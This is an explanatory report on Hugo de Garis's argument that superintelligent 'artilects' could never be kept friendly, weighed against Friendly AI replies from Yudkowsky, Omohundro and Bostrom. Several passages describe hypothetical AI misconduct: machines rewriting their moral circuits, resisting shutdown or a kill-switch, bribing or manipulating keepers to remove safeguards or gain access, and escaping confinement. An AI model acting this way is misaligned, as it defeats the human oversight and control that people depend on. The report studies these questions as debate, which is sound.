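# Hugo de Garis and the claim that superior machines could never be kept friendly

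## Who is Hugo de Garis, and what is Friendly AI?

Hugo de Garis (born 1947) is a retired Australian researcher in artificial intelligence. Through the 1990s he tried to build what he called an artificial brain, while warning that machines descended from such work might one day exterminate humanity. He called these machines, which would be vastly more intelligent than any human, "artilects", from "artificial intellect". His central claim, which this report calls the infeasibility claim, is that no human method can ensure that a machine so superior to people will stay friendly to them. While he was drafting his book on the subject, a small American group proposed to do roughly what he thought impossible, and called it Friendly AI.

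### An artificial brain by 2001

De Garis describes his life in *The Artilect War* (2001), a draft of the book he published in 2005. He grew up in Australia, earned degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics, and left for England in his early twenties. He tutored Cambridge undergraduates in mathematics, moved to Brussels, worked with computers in industry until he got bored, and at 40 went back to university for a doctorate in artificial intelligence. There, from about 1989, he worked on neural networks, programs in which many simple units pass signals to one another somewhat as brain cells do, and he bred these networks rather than designing them.

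De Garis moved to Japan in 1992 on a postdoctoral fellowship. A year later he joined ATR, a telecommunications research institute near Kyoto, and began announcing in papers that he would build a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001. Most researchers at the time worked with networks of tens or hundreds of neurons, and by his own account they laughed at him.

He missed the target, though by less than one might expect. The engineer Michael Korkin built him a special computer, the CAM-Brain Machine, which could handle about 75 million neurons. Bashor (1999), in *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*, reported that de Garis expected a robot kitten with an artificial brain to be running about a laboratory floor within a couple of years. But early in 2001 de Garis admitted that he still had no artificial brain to show and that some journalists were losing patience. By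 then he had moved to Starlab, a research laboratory in Brussels that went bankrupt the same year. He taught at Utah State University until 2006 and then in China. In a 2008 conference paper also titled *The Artilect War*, he describes directing an attempt at Xiamen University to build a Chinese artificial brain out of 15,000 evolved networks, on a budget of 3 million yuan over four years. He retired in 2010. According to Danaylov (2012), in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, he then returned to advanced mathematics and physics and put his home-made lectures on YouTube.

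De Garis has been giving warnings for as long as he has been doing the engineering. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), a magazine article for other AI researchers, he predicted that the question of which species should rule the planet would dominate the politics of the next century, and he called for a world conference about it. *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), a philosophical companion piece he wrote that May, already contains most of what he would repeat for twenty years. He knew how his ideas sounded. He reports that he urged the philosopher Peter Singer to write a book on the ethics of artilects, and that Singer answered that he could not decide where the ideas fell between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time".

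### Building what nobody designed

De Garis used a method he called evolutionary engineering, which builds a system by random variation and selection of whatever works, without designing its internal structure. The method matters to his argument because it produces things that work but that nobody understands.

His doctoral experiment is the easiest case to follow. He tried to make a pair of stick legs walk across a computer screen, using a network of 16 artificial neurons to control them. Each neuron was connected to every neuron, including itself, which makes 256 connections. Every connection has a weight, a number between −1 and +1 that multiplies the signal passing through it, and the weights determine how the network behaves. De Garis wrote each weight in 8 bits, so a string of 2,048 zeros and ones described the whole network. Then the computer did the following.

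1. It generated 100 random strings and built the network that each one described.
2. It gave every network the same starting signals, used the outputs to set the angles of the legs, and measured how far the legs walked in a fixed time. That distance was the network's score.
3. It discarded the strings with low scores and copied those with high ones.
4. It altered the copies at random, here and there flipping a 0 to a 1 or the reverse, and sometimes cutting two strings at the same point and swapping the pieces.
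5. It went back to the second step with the new strings, hundreds of times over.

Almost all the random changes do harm; de Garis put the share at 99 per cent in a short account for Times Higher Education. But occasionally an altered copy outperforms its parent, its descendants replace the rest, and the score gradually rises. After some coaxing, this process produced legs that walked.

In 1992 an acquaintance told de Garis about chips that could be rewired repeatedly by loading a new string of bits, and he realized he could run the same procedure on physical circuits at electronic speed. He called this evolvable hardware, and it led to the CAM-Brain Machine. In *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara reported that the machine could evolve a circuit of roughly 1,000 neurons in about one second, growing and scoring tens of thousands of candidate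 circuits in that time.

The five steps work without anyone knowing why a winning network wins. Selection needs only a single number per candidate, and the network's complexity doesn't matter as long as that number keeps rising. De Garis (1996), in *"CAM-Brain": ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, called this "complexity independence" and concluded that "what is too complex to be humanly designable, might still be buildable". He acknowledged that the method "may not be good science", since its products "tend to be black boxes".

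People guided part of the process. They chose how to score every circuit, and they were to wire the finished circuits together into a brain by hand. In 1996 de Garis wrote that virtually every network he had tried to evolve had evolved. Five years later, with the new machine, some circuits would not evolve at all, and he was calling the work a "black art" with no theory to guide it. A high score shows that a circuit did its task on the tests that somebody ran, but not how it did the task or what it would do in a situation nobody tried. De Garis expected people to build artilects in this way, and much of his distrust of guarantees comes from this.

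### Control and friendliness

The idea of a machine far more intelligent than humans predates de Garis's work. Writers now mostly call such a machine a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every domain. The statistician I. J. Good called it an ultraintelligent machine. He opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though others date it to 1965) by stating that human survival depends on building one early.

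Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine, which surpasses people at every intellectual activity, could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. The better machine could design one better still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This is the extreme case of self-modification, where a machine changes its own design or that of its successors. It raises the problem of goal preservation, which is whether the goals that people put into the first machine survive the redesigns. An ordinary machine does not pose this problem.

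Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A Gizmodo article complains that people who quote the passage usually drop this condition. The complaint is fair, since even the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, the institute that took up Friendly AI, ends the quotation just before it.

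Good expected the machine to explain how to control it, rather than people to work this out themselves. But a machine that would honestly explain this is already well disposed towards the people asking, so control depends on what the machine wants. Good had addressed this directly a few years earlier in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

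Control and friendliness are different hopes. Control is the human power to direct, correct or stop a machine, whatever its goals. Friendliness concerns the goals themselves. Either can exist without the other. A prisoner under guard is under control but may hate the guards, and a surgeon means well by an unconscious patient who has no control over her.

The best-known proposal for safe robots combines human welfare with obedience. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories three laws in strict order of priority, which Conscious Entities' *Three Laws of Robotics* (2017) sets out in full. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First Law. It must also protect its own existence, as long as that conflicts with neither of the other two. Because the First Law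 takes priority over the Second, an Asimov robot will disobey its owner to save somebody's life. The laws also presuppose that a robot stays as its makers built it. De Garis wrote that "Asimov's robots were not artilects" and thought the laws useless for machines that make random changes to themselves.

### Friendly AI

Friendly AI is the project of building a superintelligence whose goals stay good for humans as it improves itself. It came from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, a research group founded around him in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). After eight months of work, the institute released a book-length draft for comment in April 2001. The first full version, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), followed in June.

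In Yudkowsky's definition of Friendly AI, AI systems that make real-world plans should act in ways that benefit humans and do not harm them, however far past the human level they advance. He argued that a design must not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such tricks fail in the long run. He also wrote that the cautious assumption is that nobody can constrain such an AI by force.

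Nine years later, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, restated the aim as benevolent motivations that stay "reliably stable under self-improvement". They argued that nobody can guarantee the outcomes of an AI's actions, but that it may be possible to guarantee what the AI is trying to do. They gave the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Inspecting the program could not have shown that it would win, but could show that it searched for winning positions and not for losing ones. Since code runs on a chip that is almost perfectly deterministic, they hoped for strong guarantees of this kind, including about how the AI rewrites itself.

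They used Gandhi to explain why a machine that can rewrite itself should keep its goals. If Gandhi were offered a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he does not now want people killed. By the same logic, an AI should protect most goals it might have, provided that it can correctly foresee what a change to its code will do. They therefore wanted to find, among all possible minds, one that prefers to be friendly, rather than add a conscience module to hold the AI back against its own preferences, which is roughly how Asimov's laws work. They thought the AI might learn its values by observing people and asking them questions, instead of being given a fixed list. Human values are too complicated for such a list, and people's explicit morals change, so an AI with the values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

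All of this was a research programme without a design, and its authors said only that guarantees "may" be possible. The Deep Blue example also depends on people having written Deep Blue's search and knowing where to find it in the program, whereas an evolved network like de Garis's has no such place to look.

### Three claims of different strength

On control, de Garis and Yudkowsky hardly disagree. An artilect, de Garis wrote in 1990, is by definition beyond human control. He accepted that people would build machines that are clearly intelligent and entirely obedient, but he did not count those as artilects. The quarrel is over friendliness, and there the debate often runs together claims that need quite different support:

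- Nobody can prove that a vastly superior machine will stay friendly.
- Nobody can even be confident that it will.
- Such a machine will probably turn hostile.

People are often confident without proof. No engineer can prove that a given airliner will land safely, but passengers board it because airliners have a long record and engineers understand why the wings hold. In this dispute, a guarantee means certainty or a risk too small to matter, and confidence is weaker. An argument that moves from "no proof" to "no confidence" must also show that the ordinary grounds for confidence fail when a machine is vastly more intelligent than its makers.

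It is harder still to show that the machines would probably be hostile. If their attitudes are truly unpredictable, nobody can predict that they will be bad. Anyone who expects hostility needs some account of what such machines would want.

De Garis asserted that friendliness can be neither proven nor relied on, and he treated hostility as a risk. His usual wording supports only the weakest of the three claims, that friendliness cannot be proven. In 1990 he wrote that humans "could never be sure" that the artilects' attitudes would remain favourable, and that hostilities "cannot be excluded". In 2001 he granted that artilects might respect people as their parents, and objected only that "you could not be certain" of it. Elsewhere he denied that people could rely on artilects' friendliness, saying that people could only sit back and observe how artilects change, or that artilects' behaviour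 will be too complex to predict.

His tone can be darker than his claims. He describes a recurring nightmare in which artilects kill his descendants, and he says he is not optimistic about humanity's survival. But the disaster he called almost certain was a war between people who want to build artilects and people who would stop them at any cost.

Yudkowsky and colleagues believed the problem could be solved, but they were in one respect more pessimistic than de Garis. They dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction and expected a superintelligence to be indifferent to humans rather than malicious. It could take all the energy and other scarce resources that humans need to live, and if it found uses for them that served its goals better than keeping people alive, human survival "would become unlikely". They thought a broad range of AI designs, many of which would seem safe at first,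 could lead to this outcome. De Garis, who thought the problem had no solution, said only that it might happen.

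## Why did de Garis think no guarantee could hold?

De Garis made his case in three main texts: a philosophical paper he wrote in 1989, a book he was drafting in 2001, and a 2012 polemic against the Singularity Institute. In the paper he worried mostly about what machines would do to themselves, but in the later texts he gave more weight to how people would have to build them, since by then he had spent years evolving circuits that nobody could explain.

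### Machines that experiment on themselves

In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis contrasted artilects with human brains. Genes fix the layout of a human brain, and its neurons signal at hundreds of metres a second. An artilect could signal at close to the speed of light, roughly a million times faster, and add components with no obvious limit. It could also run what he called "Darwinian experiments" on itself, changing part of its structure and keeping the change if it helped. The smarter the machine became, the better and faster it would do this, until people seemed to artilects as mice seem to people.

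I. J. Good had described the same runaway process, but in his version each machine designs a better one. De Garis's artilect would improve itself partly by Darwinian trial and error. He allowed that it might discover principles of intelligence and use them to restructure itself, but he thought the Darwinian route was inherently random, and his distrust began with that randomness.

An experimenter needs some way to tell a good result from a bad one. When de Garis evolved his stick legs, he scored the networks by the distance walked, and no network could change how it was scored. An artilect that experiments on itself has to supply its own standard. This is not very difficult for most of its parts. If it swaps one memory circuit for another, some higher part of the machine can compare the two and choose the one that recalls more. But a machine is a finite physical object, so the chain of higher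 parts must end in structures that govern all the rest and that no other part evaluates. De Garis called these "givens". If the artilect modifies a given, he asked, how can it judge the quality of the change, and what does "quality" mean at that level?

Suppose a machine's topmost rule is to prefer whichever version of itself solves more problems without harming anyone, and it tries out a version whose rule leaves out "without harming anyone". The new version is worse by the old rule, because it will hurt people to solve a problem, but better by the new one. There is no third rule to decide between them. The machine could use the old rule to decide, as Gandhi does when he refuses the pill in the Singularity Institute's example, but de Garis did not discuss that possibility in the paper.

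De Garis argued from biology. Reproduction, mutation, sex and death were all basic innovations that no higher authority approved. They lasted because they helped living things survive. He wrote that it was "just possible" that artilects would have no alternative to the same criterion, but he never said that a self-modifying machine must end up valuing survival above everything. If it did, its regard for human beings would last only as long as that regard helped it survive, or at least did not get in the way.

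De Garis saw a problem with his own suggestion, because survival is a useful test only where things can die, and an artilect might be as immortal as a cancer cell. If an artilect produced a modified offspring and judged the experiment a failure, the offspring might refuse to be switched off. If such offspring survived, every experiment would add another immortal being that consumed scarce resources. De Garis saw three ways out. The artilects could limit their experiments and stagnate, let newer versions replace older ones, which amounts to reproduction and death, or migrate into space in search of more resources.

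De Garis held that moral attitudes, like all psychological attitudes, are physical and chemical phenomena, and that what people consider moral is merely a result of their evolution. Any sympathy an artilect has for people resides in some physical part of it, which he called its "moral circuits", so a machine that alters itself can alter its sympathies too. If the moral circuits changed and materials on the planet ran short, artilects might decide to reduce the "ecological load" by removing the hungriest of the inferior species, humans.

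De Garis thought people could not catch such a change in time. Predicting how a structural change would affect an artilect's mind would take more than human intelligence, so people could only wait and observe the effects. Starting the machine with the best human-oriented moral code anyone could write would not help, because the experiments might change the code too.

De Garis did not count obedient machines as artilects, so his 1989 argument is about machines free to rewrite everything in themselves, including their moral circuits. The only reason he gave why every very intelligent machine must have this freedom was the speed at which a machine that had it would improve.

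### Why Asimov's laws would not hold

Readers kept suggesting ways to keep the machines friendly, and a late chapter of de Garis's book draft contains their letters and his answers. One reader proposed putting "respect for humanity" into the first artilects' BIOS, the basic program that links a computer's hardware to its operating system, so that each generation would copy it into the next. De Garis gave the same answer he gave to Asimov's three laws.

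De Garis wrote that Asimov must have imagined engineers more capable than real ones. Laws like Asimov's might suit a fairly simple system that people had designed from a blueprint, but de Garis doubted that anyone would ever design something like a human brain that way. To make a robot obey the First Law, its makers would have to know which of its circuits represent a human being, which represent harm, and where the robot decides what to do, and they don't learn this by breeding circuits for high scores.

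Combining evolved circuits makes them even harder to predict. The CAM-Brain Machine was to supply up to 64,000 modules for people to wire together. Even if every module did its own job well, de Garis expected the whole to behave unpredictably, because the modules would affect one another in ways nobody had anticipated. Sixty-four thousand modules make about two billion pairs, not counting larger groups. On his account, the builder can only watch how the brain behaves and gain experience of it.

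He expected artilects to go much further in this direction. A machine with a trillion trillion components is too large to assemble piece by piece, so he imagined growing it, as an embryo grows from a fertilized cell. A string of chemical instructions, a kind of artificial DNA, would direct the growth. Nobody could predict what a given string would grow into, so engineers would have to evolve the strings. Later artilects would run this process themselves, perhaps inside their own bodies and at electronic speed. At that point, he wrote, people would have to give up all hope of fully understanding them.

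If somebody did manage to build in a circuit that forbids harming people, it would grow from instructions like every other circuit in de Garis's scheme, and random mutation of those instructions would produce a different circuit and different behaviour. He did not think the builders could stop the mutations, since artilects have to evolve to reach very high intelligence. He did not discuss whether the builders could shield one circuit from mutation while the rest evolved.

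De Garis added, almost as an afterthought, that artilects, once smart enough, "could simply undo the human programming if they choose to". This argument differs from the others because it requires the machines to have a motive, whereas mutation could remove a safeguard by accident. With his "if", he left open whether they would have one.

De Garis also worried about ordinary learning. He gave this point to the Terrans, his name for people who oppose building artilects, in a chapter setting out their case. A factory can test a household robot before shipping it, but the robot's circuits then change with daily experience. The Terrans would ask how anyone can be sure that what it learns will stay compatible with being friendly. This problem can arise without mutation, and in machines much less intelligent than artilects.

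Other correspondents wanted to rely on control. One proposed putting a bomb inside every artilect, with people holding the trigger. De Garis thought this might work for a single isolated machine. If a whole network reached artilect level, people would have to destroy all of it, which he compared to losing the Internet and all the world's computers overnight. Millions would be out of work, and many of them would probably starve. The bomb would also give the machine a reason to regard people as a threat, much as a person would if somebody else could open a poison capsule implanted in their body at any time. An artilect with a survival instinct would want the bomb out, and could offer its keepers money or a cure for cancer in return for removing it.

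Another correspondent, who wrote AI software, thought the solution was to keep artilects away from weapons. De Garis replied that an artilect with human-level intelligence and access to sight, hearing and the world's databases could probably bribe people to give it access to them. It might discover how to run an economy without business cycles, or find a complete theory of physics, and offer that knowledge in exchange. People could deny it all contact with the world, he argued, but then there would be no point in building it. He thought even a machine with narrow access would deduce a great deal about the outside world and use its discoveries to manipulate people.

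De Garis also thought nobody could show that the risk is very small. He had the Terrans ask how the people who want to build artilects could possibly calculate it. If nobody can put a realistic number on the chance that artilects will turn on humanity, nobody can rule out that the chance is substantial. In his view, this ruled out even a looser guarantee, that the risk is too small to matter. His Terrans conclude that the only way to have no risk at all is never to build the machines.

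### The quarrel with the Singularity Institute

In August 2012 de Garis attacked the Singularity Institute in an essay on the website of H+ Magazine. The magazine belongs to the transhumanist movement, whose members want to extend human capacities through technology, and he had considered himself close to them until then. 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012), a blog post from the same month, lists five arguments from the essay. Apart from a few quoted phrases, the descriptions are the blogger's, so some of the emphasis may not be de Garis's own. One argument is political, since he thought governments would outlaw artilects whatever the institute said, and the other four are technical.

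De Garis called the first of the four arguments the tail wagging the dog. He found the idea that friendliness could survive every self-modification "ridiculous, utterly human oriented, naïve and intellectually contemptible". He argued that anyone who believes this must think humans are clever enough to anticipate the motivations of a creature trillions of trillions of times above them. The problem here is the limit of the makers' foresight, whereas in 1989 it was that the machine had nothing above its own highest rules by which to judge a change to them.

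He then returned to complexity. An ordinary computer has a von Neumann architecture, which means that it keeps its instructions in memory and carries them out in order, and the same input reliably produces the same output. De Garis expected artilects to be enormous neural networks modelled on the brain, too complex for anyone to understand by the time they approached human intelligence. The only way to find out what one would do would be to run it, and if it turned out to be unfriendly, it would be too late. Evolutionary engineering had always worked by running networks to see what they did. When a bad network made the stick legs fall over, the computer discarded it and tried the next, but an experimenter can't do that with a network that outwits him.

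De Garis also argued that builders would have to use genetic algorithms, the breeding procedure he had used since his doctorate. In his 2008 conference paper, he had explained that the brain has about a quadrillion connections and that he thought a machine on that scale too complex to build any other way. 33rd Square calls this "evolutionary engineering inevitability" and reports that he thought the algorithms would carry their unpredictability into any powerful system made with them. If he was right, the institute might find a safe design on paper, but everyone might still build something else.

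The argument about unsafe mutations is the oddest of the four. Even if the institute succeeded and somebody built a machine whose code was friendly exactly as intended, cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, would still strike its circuits. Circuits at molecular scale are so small that a strike could change them, and the mutated artilect might then pursue goals that conflict with ours. The more components a machine had, the more often this could happen. If a ray disturbed each component only once in a billion billion years (an illustrative rate), a machine with a trillion trillion components would still suffer a million disturbances a year.

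33rd Square treats this argument as a continuation of the one about complexity, but it would apply even to a machine whose makers understood it perfectly. It is also the only one in which de Garis responds directly to the institute's own reasoning. Yudkowsky and colleagues had hoped for strong guarantees partly because a chip is almost perfectly deterministic, and de Garis denied that the chips in an artilect would be. This is hard to reconcile with his 2008 paper, in which he predicted that artilects would run on a kind of quantum computer that is "robust against noise".

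### A trillion trillion times

De Garis's phrase "trillions of trillions" comes from a short calculation, which he set out in 2008.

- A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. Each connects to about 10⁴ others, and each connection signals at no more than about 10 bits a second. That makes 10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ bit operations a second.
- A hand-held artilect would store one bit on every atom. An object the size of an apple has about 10²⁴ atoms, and de Garis assumed that an atom can switch between its two states in a femtosecond, which is 10⁻¹⁵ of a second. That makes 10²⁴ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁹ operations a second, which he rounded to "roughly" 10⁴⁰.

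Dividing 10⁴⁰ by the brain's 10¹⁶ operations a second gives 10²⁴, a trillion trillion. Without the rounding, the result would be a tenth as large, which doesn't affect de Garis's point. By his figures, an artilect the size of an asteroid would reach 10⁵² operations a second, or 10³⁶ times the brain's rate.

At the end of *Humanity Won't Be Augmented, It Will Be Drowned*, de Garis (2012) claimed that a cubic millimetre of sand would have a quintillion (10¹⁸) times the computing capacity of a human brain if each atom handled one bit and switched in a femtosecond. The figure is about right on those assumptions. He used it against transhumanists who hoped to keep pace with the machines by adding components to their own brains. He argued that anyone who added a grain of such material would become almost entirely artilect, with only a trace of human.

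In the book draft he said that even these numbers were too small, because artilects would be quantum computers and a quantum computer with N bits can work on 2ᴺ states at once. This overstates what quantum computers can do, because a measurement returns only one result from all those states. They have a large advantage on particular kinds of problem and none on many others. De Garis conceded that it was debatable whether machines on that scale would ever be possible.

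The hand-held figure also depends on a date. De Garis extrapolated Moore's law, the trend by which the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two, and concluded that technology would store one bit on one atom by about 2020. Laboratories achieved this early, in 2017, when IBM physicists used a scanning tunnelling microscope to write a bit to a single holmium atom and read it back. But the forecast failed for devices. A hand-held object was supposed to hold 10²⁴ bits, and a portable drive of 2020 held a few terabytes, or a few times 10¹³ bits, which is less than a ten-billionth of that. Closing the gap would take about 34 more doublings, or nearly seventy years at one every two years.

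Shrinking the components would not have been enough, because chips are flat. At one bit per atom, a single layer of atoms from an apple would hold about 10¹⁶ bits, and filling the whole volume multiplies that by a hundred million. De Garis knew that a solid block of ordinary circuits at that density would generate so much heat that it would explode. To make solid blocks possible, he relied on reversible computing, which never erases information and so in principle need not give off heat. A late arrival does not refute him, because most of his argument about friendliness would be the same if the machines came in 2120 or exceeded the brain only a millionfold.

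More seriously, the ratio doesn't show how processing capacity would become intelligence, a gap he partly admitted. In 2008 he wrote that the best supercomputers were close to the brain's processing rate and "far from being intelligent by human standards". Colleagues had earlier accused him of assuming that enough capacity alone would produce intelligence. He answered in the book that evolution already builds intelligent, conscious creatures out of molecules, so it can be done, and engineers could copy the method as closely as necessary. He expected molecular-scale tools to reveal how brains work, and eventually an "intelligence theory" that would explain why Einstein's brain outperformed other people's. This hope is surprising because he also held that nobody would ever understand an artilect, and a good theory of intelligence might be what a person would need to predict one.

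Even with the right organization, running a trillion trillion times faster would not make a machine a trillion trillion times more intelligent. In chess, a player usually has about thirty legal moves, so a program that examines every possibility does thirty times the work for each further move it looks ahead. Making it 10²⁴ times faster lets it look about sixteen moves further, counting White's and Black's moves separately. That is a crushing advantage over the slower version, but sixteen is a much smaller number than the one de Garis liked to quote. He also expected artilects to think in better ways, but he had no figure for that improvement.

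A machine's speed also does not determine what it wants, so a calculation about atoms cannot show whether the machine will be kind, hostile or uninterested. De Garis filled this gap with comparisons between people and lesser things.

### Rocks, mice and mosquitoes

In the book, de Garis compared an artilect trying to communicate with a person to a person trying to communicate with a rock. A rock changes shape over millions of years, and one might read a message into that, but nobody has the patience to wait for it. He calculated that, with its million-to-one advantage in signalling speed, a machine would finish four years of doctoral work, at fifty weeks a year and forty hours a week, in about thirty seconds. At the same ratio, a word that takes a person one second to say would last more than eleven days for the machine listening to it. He thought artilects might find human beings boring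 and ignore them.

A mouse can't study general relativity because it lacks the neural circuitry, and de Garis thought people would be just as incapable of appreciating what artilects might achieve. The same limit would keep people from understanding an artilect's reasons. In his chapter on the Terrans, he allowed that artilects might exterminate humanity for reasons no human could grasp, or for no reason at all.

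De Garis's favourite comparison, and the one that concerns morality, was with the mosquito. A mosquito consists of billions of cells, each so intricate that he likened it to a city with molecules for inhabitants, and no scientist of the twentieth century could have built one. People still swat mosquitoes without a thought. Being marvellous in themselves would likewise not protect human beings if the artilects saw them as they see insects. He also noted that people step on ants while walking in a forest, wash spiders down the plughole, and butcher cows, pigs and ducks because the meat tastes good. People kill mosquitoes because they are a nuisance, ants because they are underfoot and cows because they are useful, and they need not hate any of these animals to do so.

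One of his correspondents objected that people have evolved beyond apes and feel no urge to exterminate them. De Garis answered that the man was picturing artilects as far too human. But the mosquito comparison is also based on a human attitude, and he did not say why artilects would see us more as people see insects than as people see apes. Perhaps he didn't think he had to. He usually put the comparison as a question, asking who could say that artilects would not feel about us as we do about mosquitoes. One familiar case of a cleverer species not caring about another is enough to make someone hesitate to promise that artilects would care about us.

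## Do his arguments show that friendliness is impossible?

De Garis claims that no method could ever keep superior machines friendly, so he needs arguments that rule out every method, and raising doubts is not enough. Most of the answers to arguments like his come from Yudkowsky, who was usually replying to other people with the same objections.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

De Garis argued that people can't foresee what a mind so far above theirs will do. Yudkowsky agrees that they can't predict the details, and uses chess as an example. If he played Garry Kasparov, he couldn't predict Kasparov's next move, because anyone who could do that reliably would play as well as Kasparov. But he could predict with great confidence that Kasparov would win, because he knows that Kasparov is trying to win and is very good at it.

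His other example is a lift to the airport from a friend in a city he doesn't know. At each junction he has no idea whether his friend will turn left, turn right or drive straight on, but he is sure they will reach the airport. He would be just as sure if the friend lived on the other side of town and took a different route.

Someone who knows what a capable agent wants can predict the outcome of its actions without following each step. This works better the more capable the agent is, since a weak chess player may want to win as much as a strong one and still lose. So if people knew that an artilect aimed at their welfare, its intelligence would make a good outcome easier to predict, even if they could not follow any of its reasoning.

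Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to have proved that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a smarter-than-human system. His result concerns the specific actions that such a system will take, so Yudkowsky could accept it and keep his chess example. Yampolskiy uses as an epigraph a line in which Yudkowsky contrasts the "creative unpredictability of intelligence" with the "noisy unpredictability of a random number generator". De Garis relied on both kinds of unpredictability without separating them. The chess example addresses an artilect that is unpredictable because it outthinks everybody, as Kasparov does at chess, but not one whose mutated circuits make it unpredictable in the way dice are.

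Some critics try to prove that friendliness is impossible by appealing to the halting problem, a theorem by which no general method can tell what an arbitrary program will do. Yudkowsky (2006) replied, in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, that engineers can build chips that multiply reliably because they deliberately use designs they understand. He added that an engineer can certify a bridge for vehicles of up to 30 tons without having a theory of every possible structure, or even knowing the exact load at which this bridge would collapse. She needs only one design that she knows will hold at least 30 tons. Friendly AI likewise requires only one machine whose makers know what it is trying to do.

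### Why would it drop its goals?

The chess example works only because Yudkowsky knows what Kasparov wants, but in 2012 de Garis said that people can't anticipate an artilect's motivations. The dispute therefore depends on where a machine's motivations come from.

De Garis had written that artilects, once smart enough, could undo their human programming if they chose to. In his essay *Ghosts in the Machine*, Yudkowsky lists this among the three most common first reactions to Friendly AI and asks, "And where does that decision come from?" A machine has no self separate from its program, so it decides by running that program. If it deletes a rule about human welfare, something else in the program made the deletion look like a good idea.

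Yudkowsky named the jump from "could" to "would" the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that doesn't mean it will, because it would also need a reason to. Likewise, a machine able to abandon its goals would need a reason to do so.

Steve Omohundro, another computer scientist, argued that a machine would normally have a strong reason to keep its goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) treats a change of goals as an action like any other, which the machine judges by its current goals. He imagines an agent that loves books and an arsonist who wants to alter it so that it enjoys burning them. By the agent's present standard, a future in which it burns books is terrible, so it will go to great lengths to stop the arsonist. Gandhi refuses his pill for the same reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*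 (2014), called this "goal-content integrity" and listed it among the things that agents with almost any final goal would have reason to want. He allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that might adopt a new goal so that others who can inspect its mind will trust it.

This also answers much of de Garis's worry about how an artilect could judge a change to its "givens". A machine that works out the consequences before it makes the change can judge them by the standard it still has. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical machine along these lines, the Gödel machine. In his description, it starts with axioms that describe its hardware, code and goal, and it rewrites part of its code only after finding a proof that the rewrite is useful by that goal.

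Omohundro agrees with de Garis about restraints. He considers locking up a machine's hardware and not telling it how to reach its own code, and concludes that an intelligent system would treat such barriers as problems to solve. It might alter the software that confines it, or trick a human operator into doing so. De Garis said much the same to correspondents who proposed bombs and isolation as safeguards. But when Yudkowsky wrote "You just build the conscience, and that is the AI," he was describing how to build the AI rather than how to restrain it.

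People who expect a machine to outgrow its goals often attribute a human reaction to it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the covers of old pulp magazines, on which an insect-like alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. Told that a giant insect would surely prefer other giant insects, the illustrator may answer that an advanced alien will notice how much nicer soft skin is and re-engineer itself to like it. But an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want to like anything else. Likewise, a clever machine that saw that its concern for people was arbitrary would have no reason to delete it unless it cared more about avoiding arbitrariness than about people.

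But the argument holds only if the machine, like Gandhi, knows what a change will do to it. It might be able to rewrite itself well before it can foresee the results, and during that time the argument gives no reason to expect its goals to survive.

### Mosquitoes did not build us

De Garis asked who could say that artilects would not feel about people as people feel about mosquitoes. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, replied that mosquitoes had no part in deciding what people care about. They wrote that people will create their own successors, and so may be able to influence those successors' goals.

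An artilect need not share the human attitude to insects. Yudkowsky pictures all possible minds as a huge map on which the whole human species is a tiny dot, and he writes that two AI designs might be less similar to each other "than you are to a petunia". Even humans don't all share the attitude. Jain monks sweep the ground ahead of them to avoid stepping on insects. They are no less intelligent than people who swat mosquitoes, but they have different values.

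Still, making something doesn't ensure that it wants what its maker selected for. Natural selection shaped humans by keeping whatever helped their ancestors have surviving descendants, yet humans use contraception. They want sex, company and comfort, which used to lead to descendants fairly reliably, and once they were clever enough they found ways to have these without having children. This precedent is much closer to de Garis's method than the mosquito is, because he also planned to make minds by keeping whatever scored well.

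### A goal that nobody can find

De Garis's best reply to the goal-preservation argument draws on his own networks. The argument assumes that a machine has a goal and can recognize a change that would damage that goal. The network that made his stick legs walk contained no representation of walking, because the scoring happened outside it. If someone had made such a network vastly more intelligent, it is hard to say which of its weights it should have protected, or why.

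Larger evolved systems might have something like goals, spread across millions of parts and partly in conflict with one another. Humans already have evolved minds of this kind, and they do not guard their goals very carefully. People have children knowing that parenthood will change what they care about, and many look forward to that change. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him a killer, but many smaller changes would leave a person unsure whether to refuse, and a long series of them could leave her with very different goals.

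Yudkowsky conceded much of this in the 2006 draft. He described one path to catastrophe in which an AI comes about through an "accretion of working algorithms", and the researchers believe it is friendly without deeply understanding how the whole system works. He compared this with the earlier faith that a neural network trained by backpropagation, a procedure that adjusts every connection to reduce the network's errors, would turn out to be intelligent. He thought this was closer to alchemy than to engineering. The comparison was a poor forecast, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks trained by backpropagation, but his complaint about researchers' lack of understanding has held up better. De Garis was wrong that builders would have to use genetic algorithms, but they did end up with systems that they select by performance and whose goals, if any, they can't simply look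 up.

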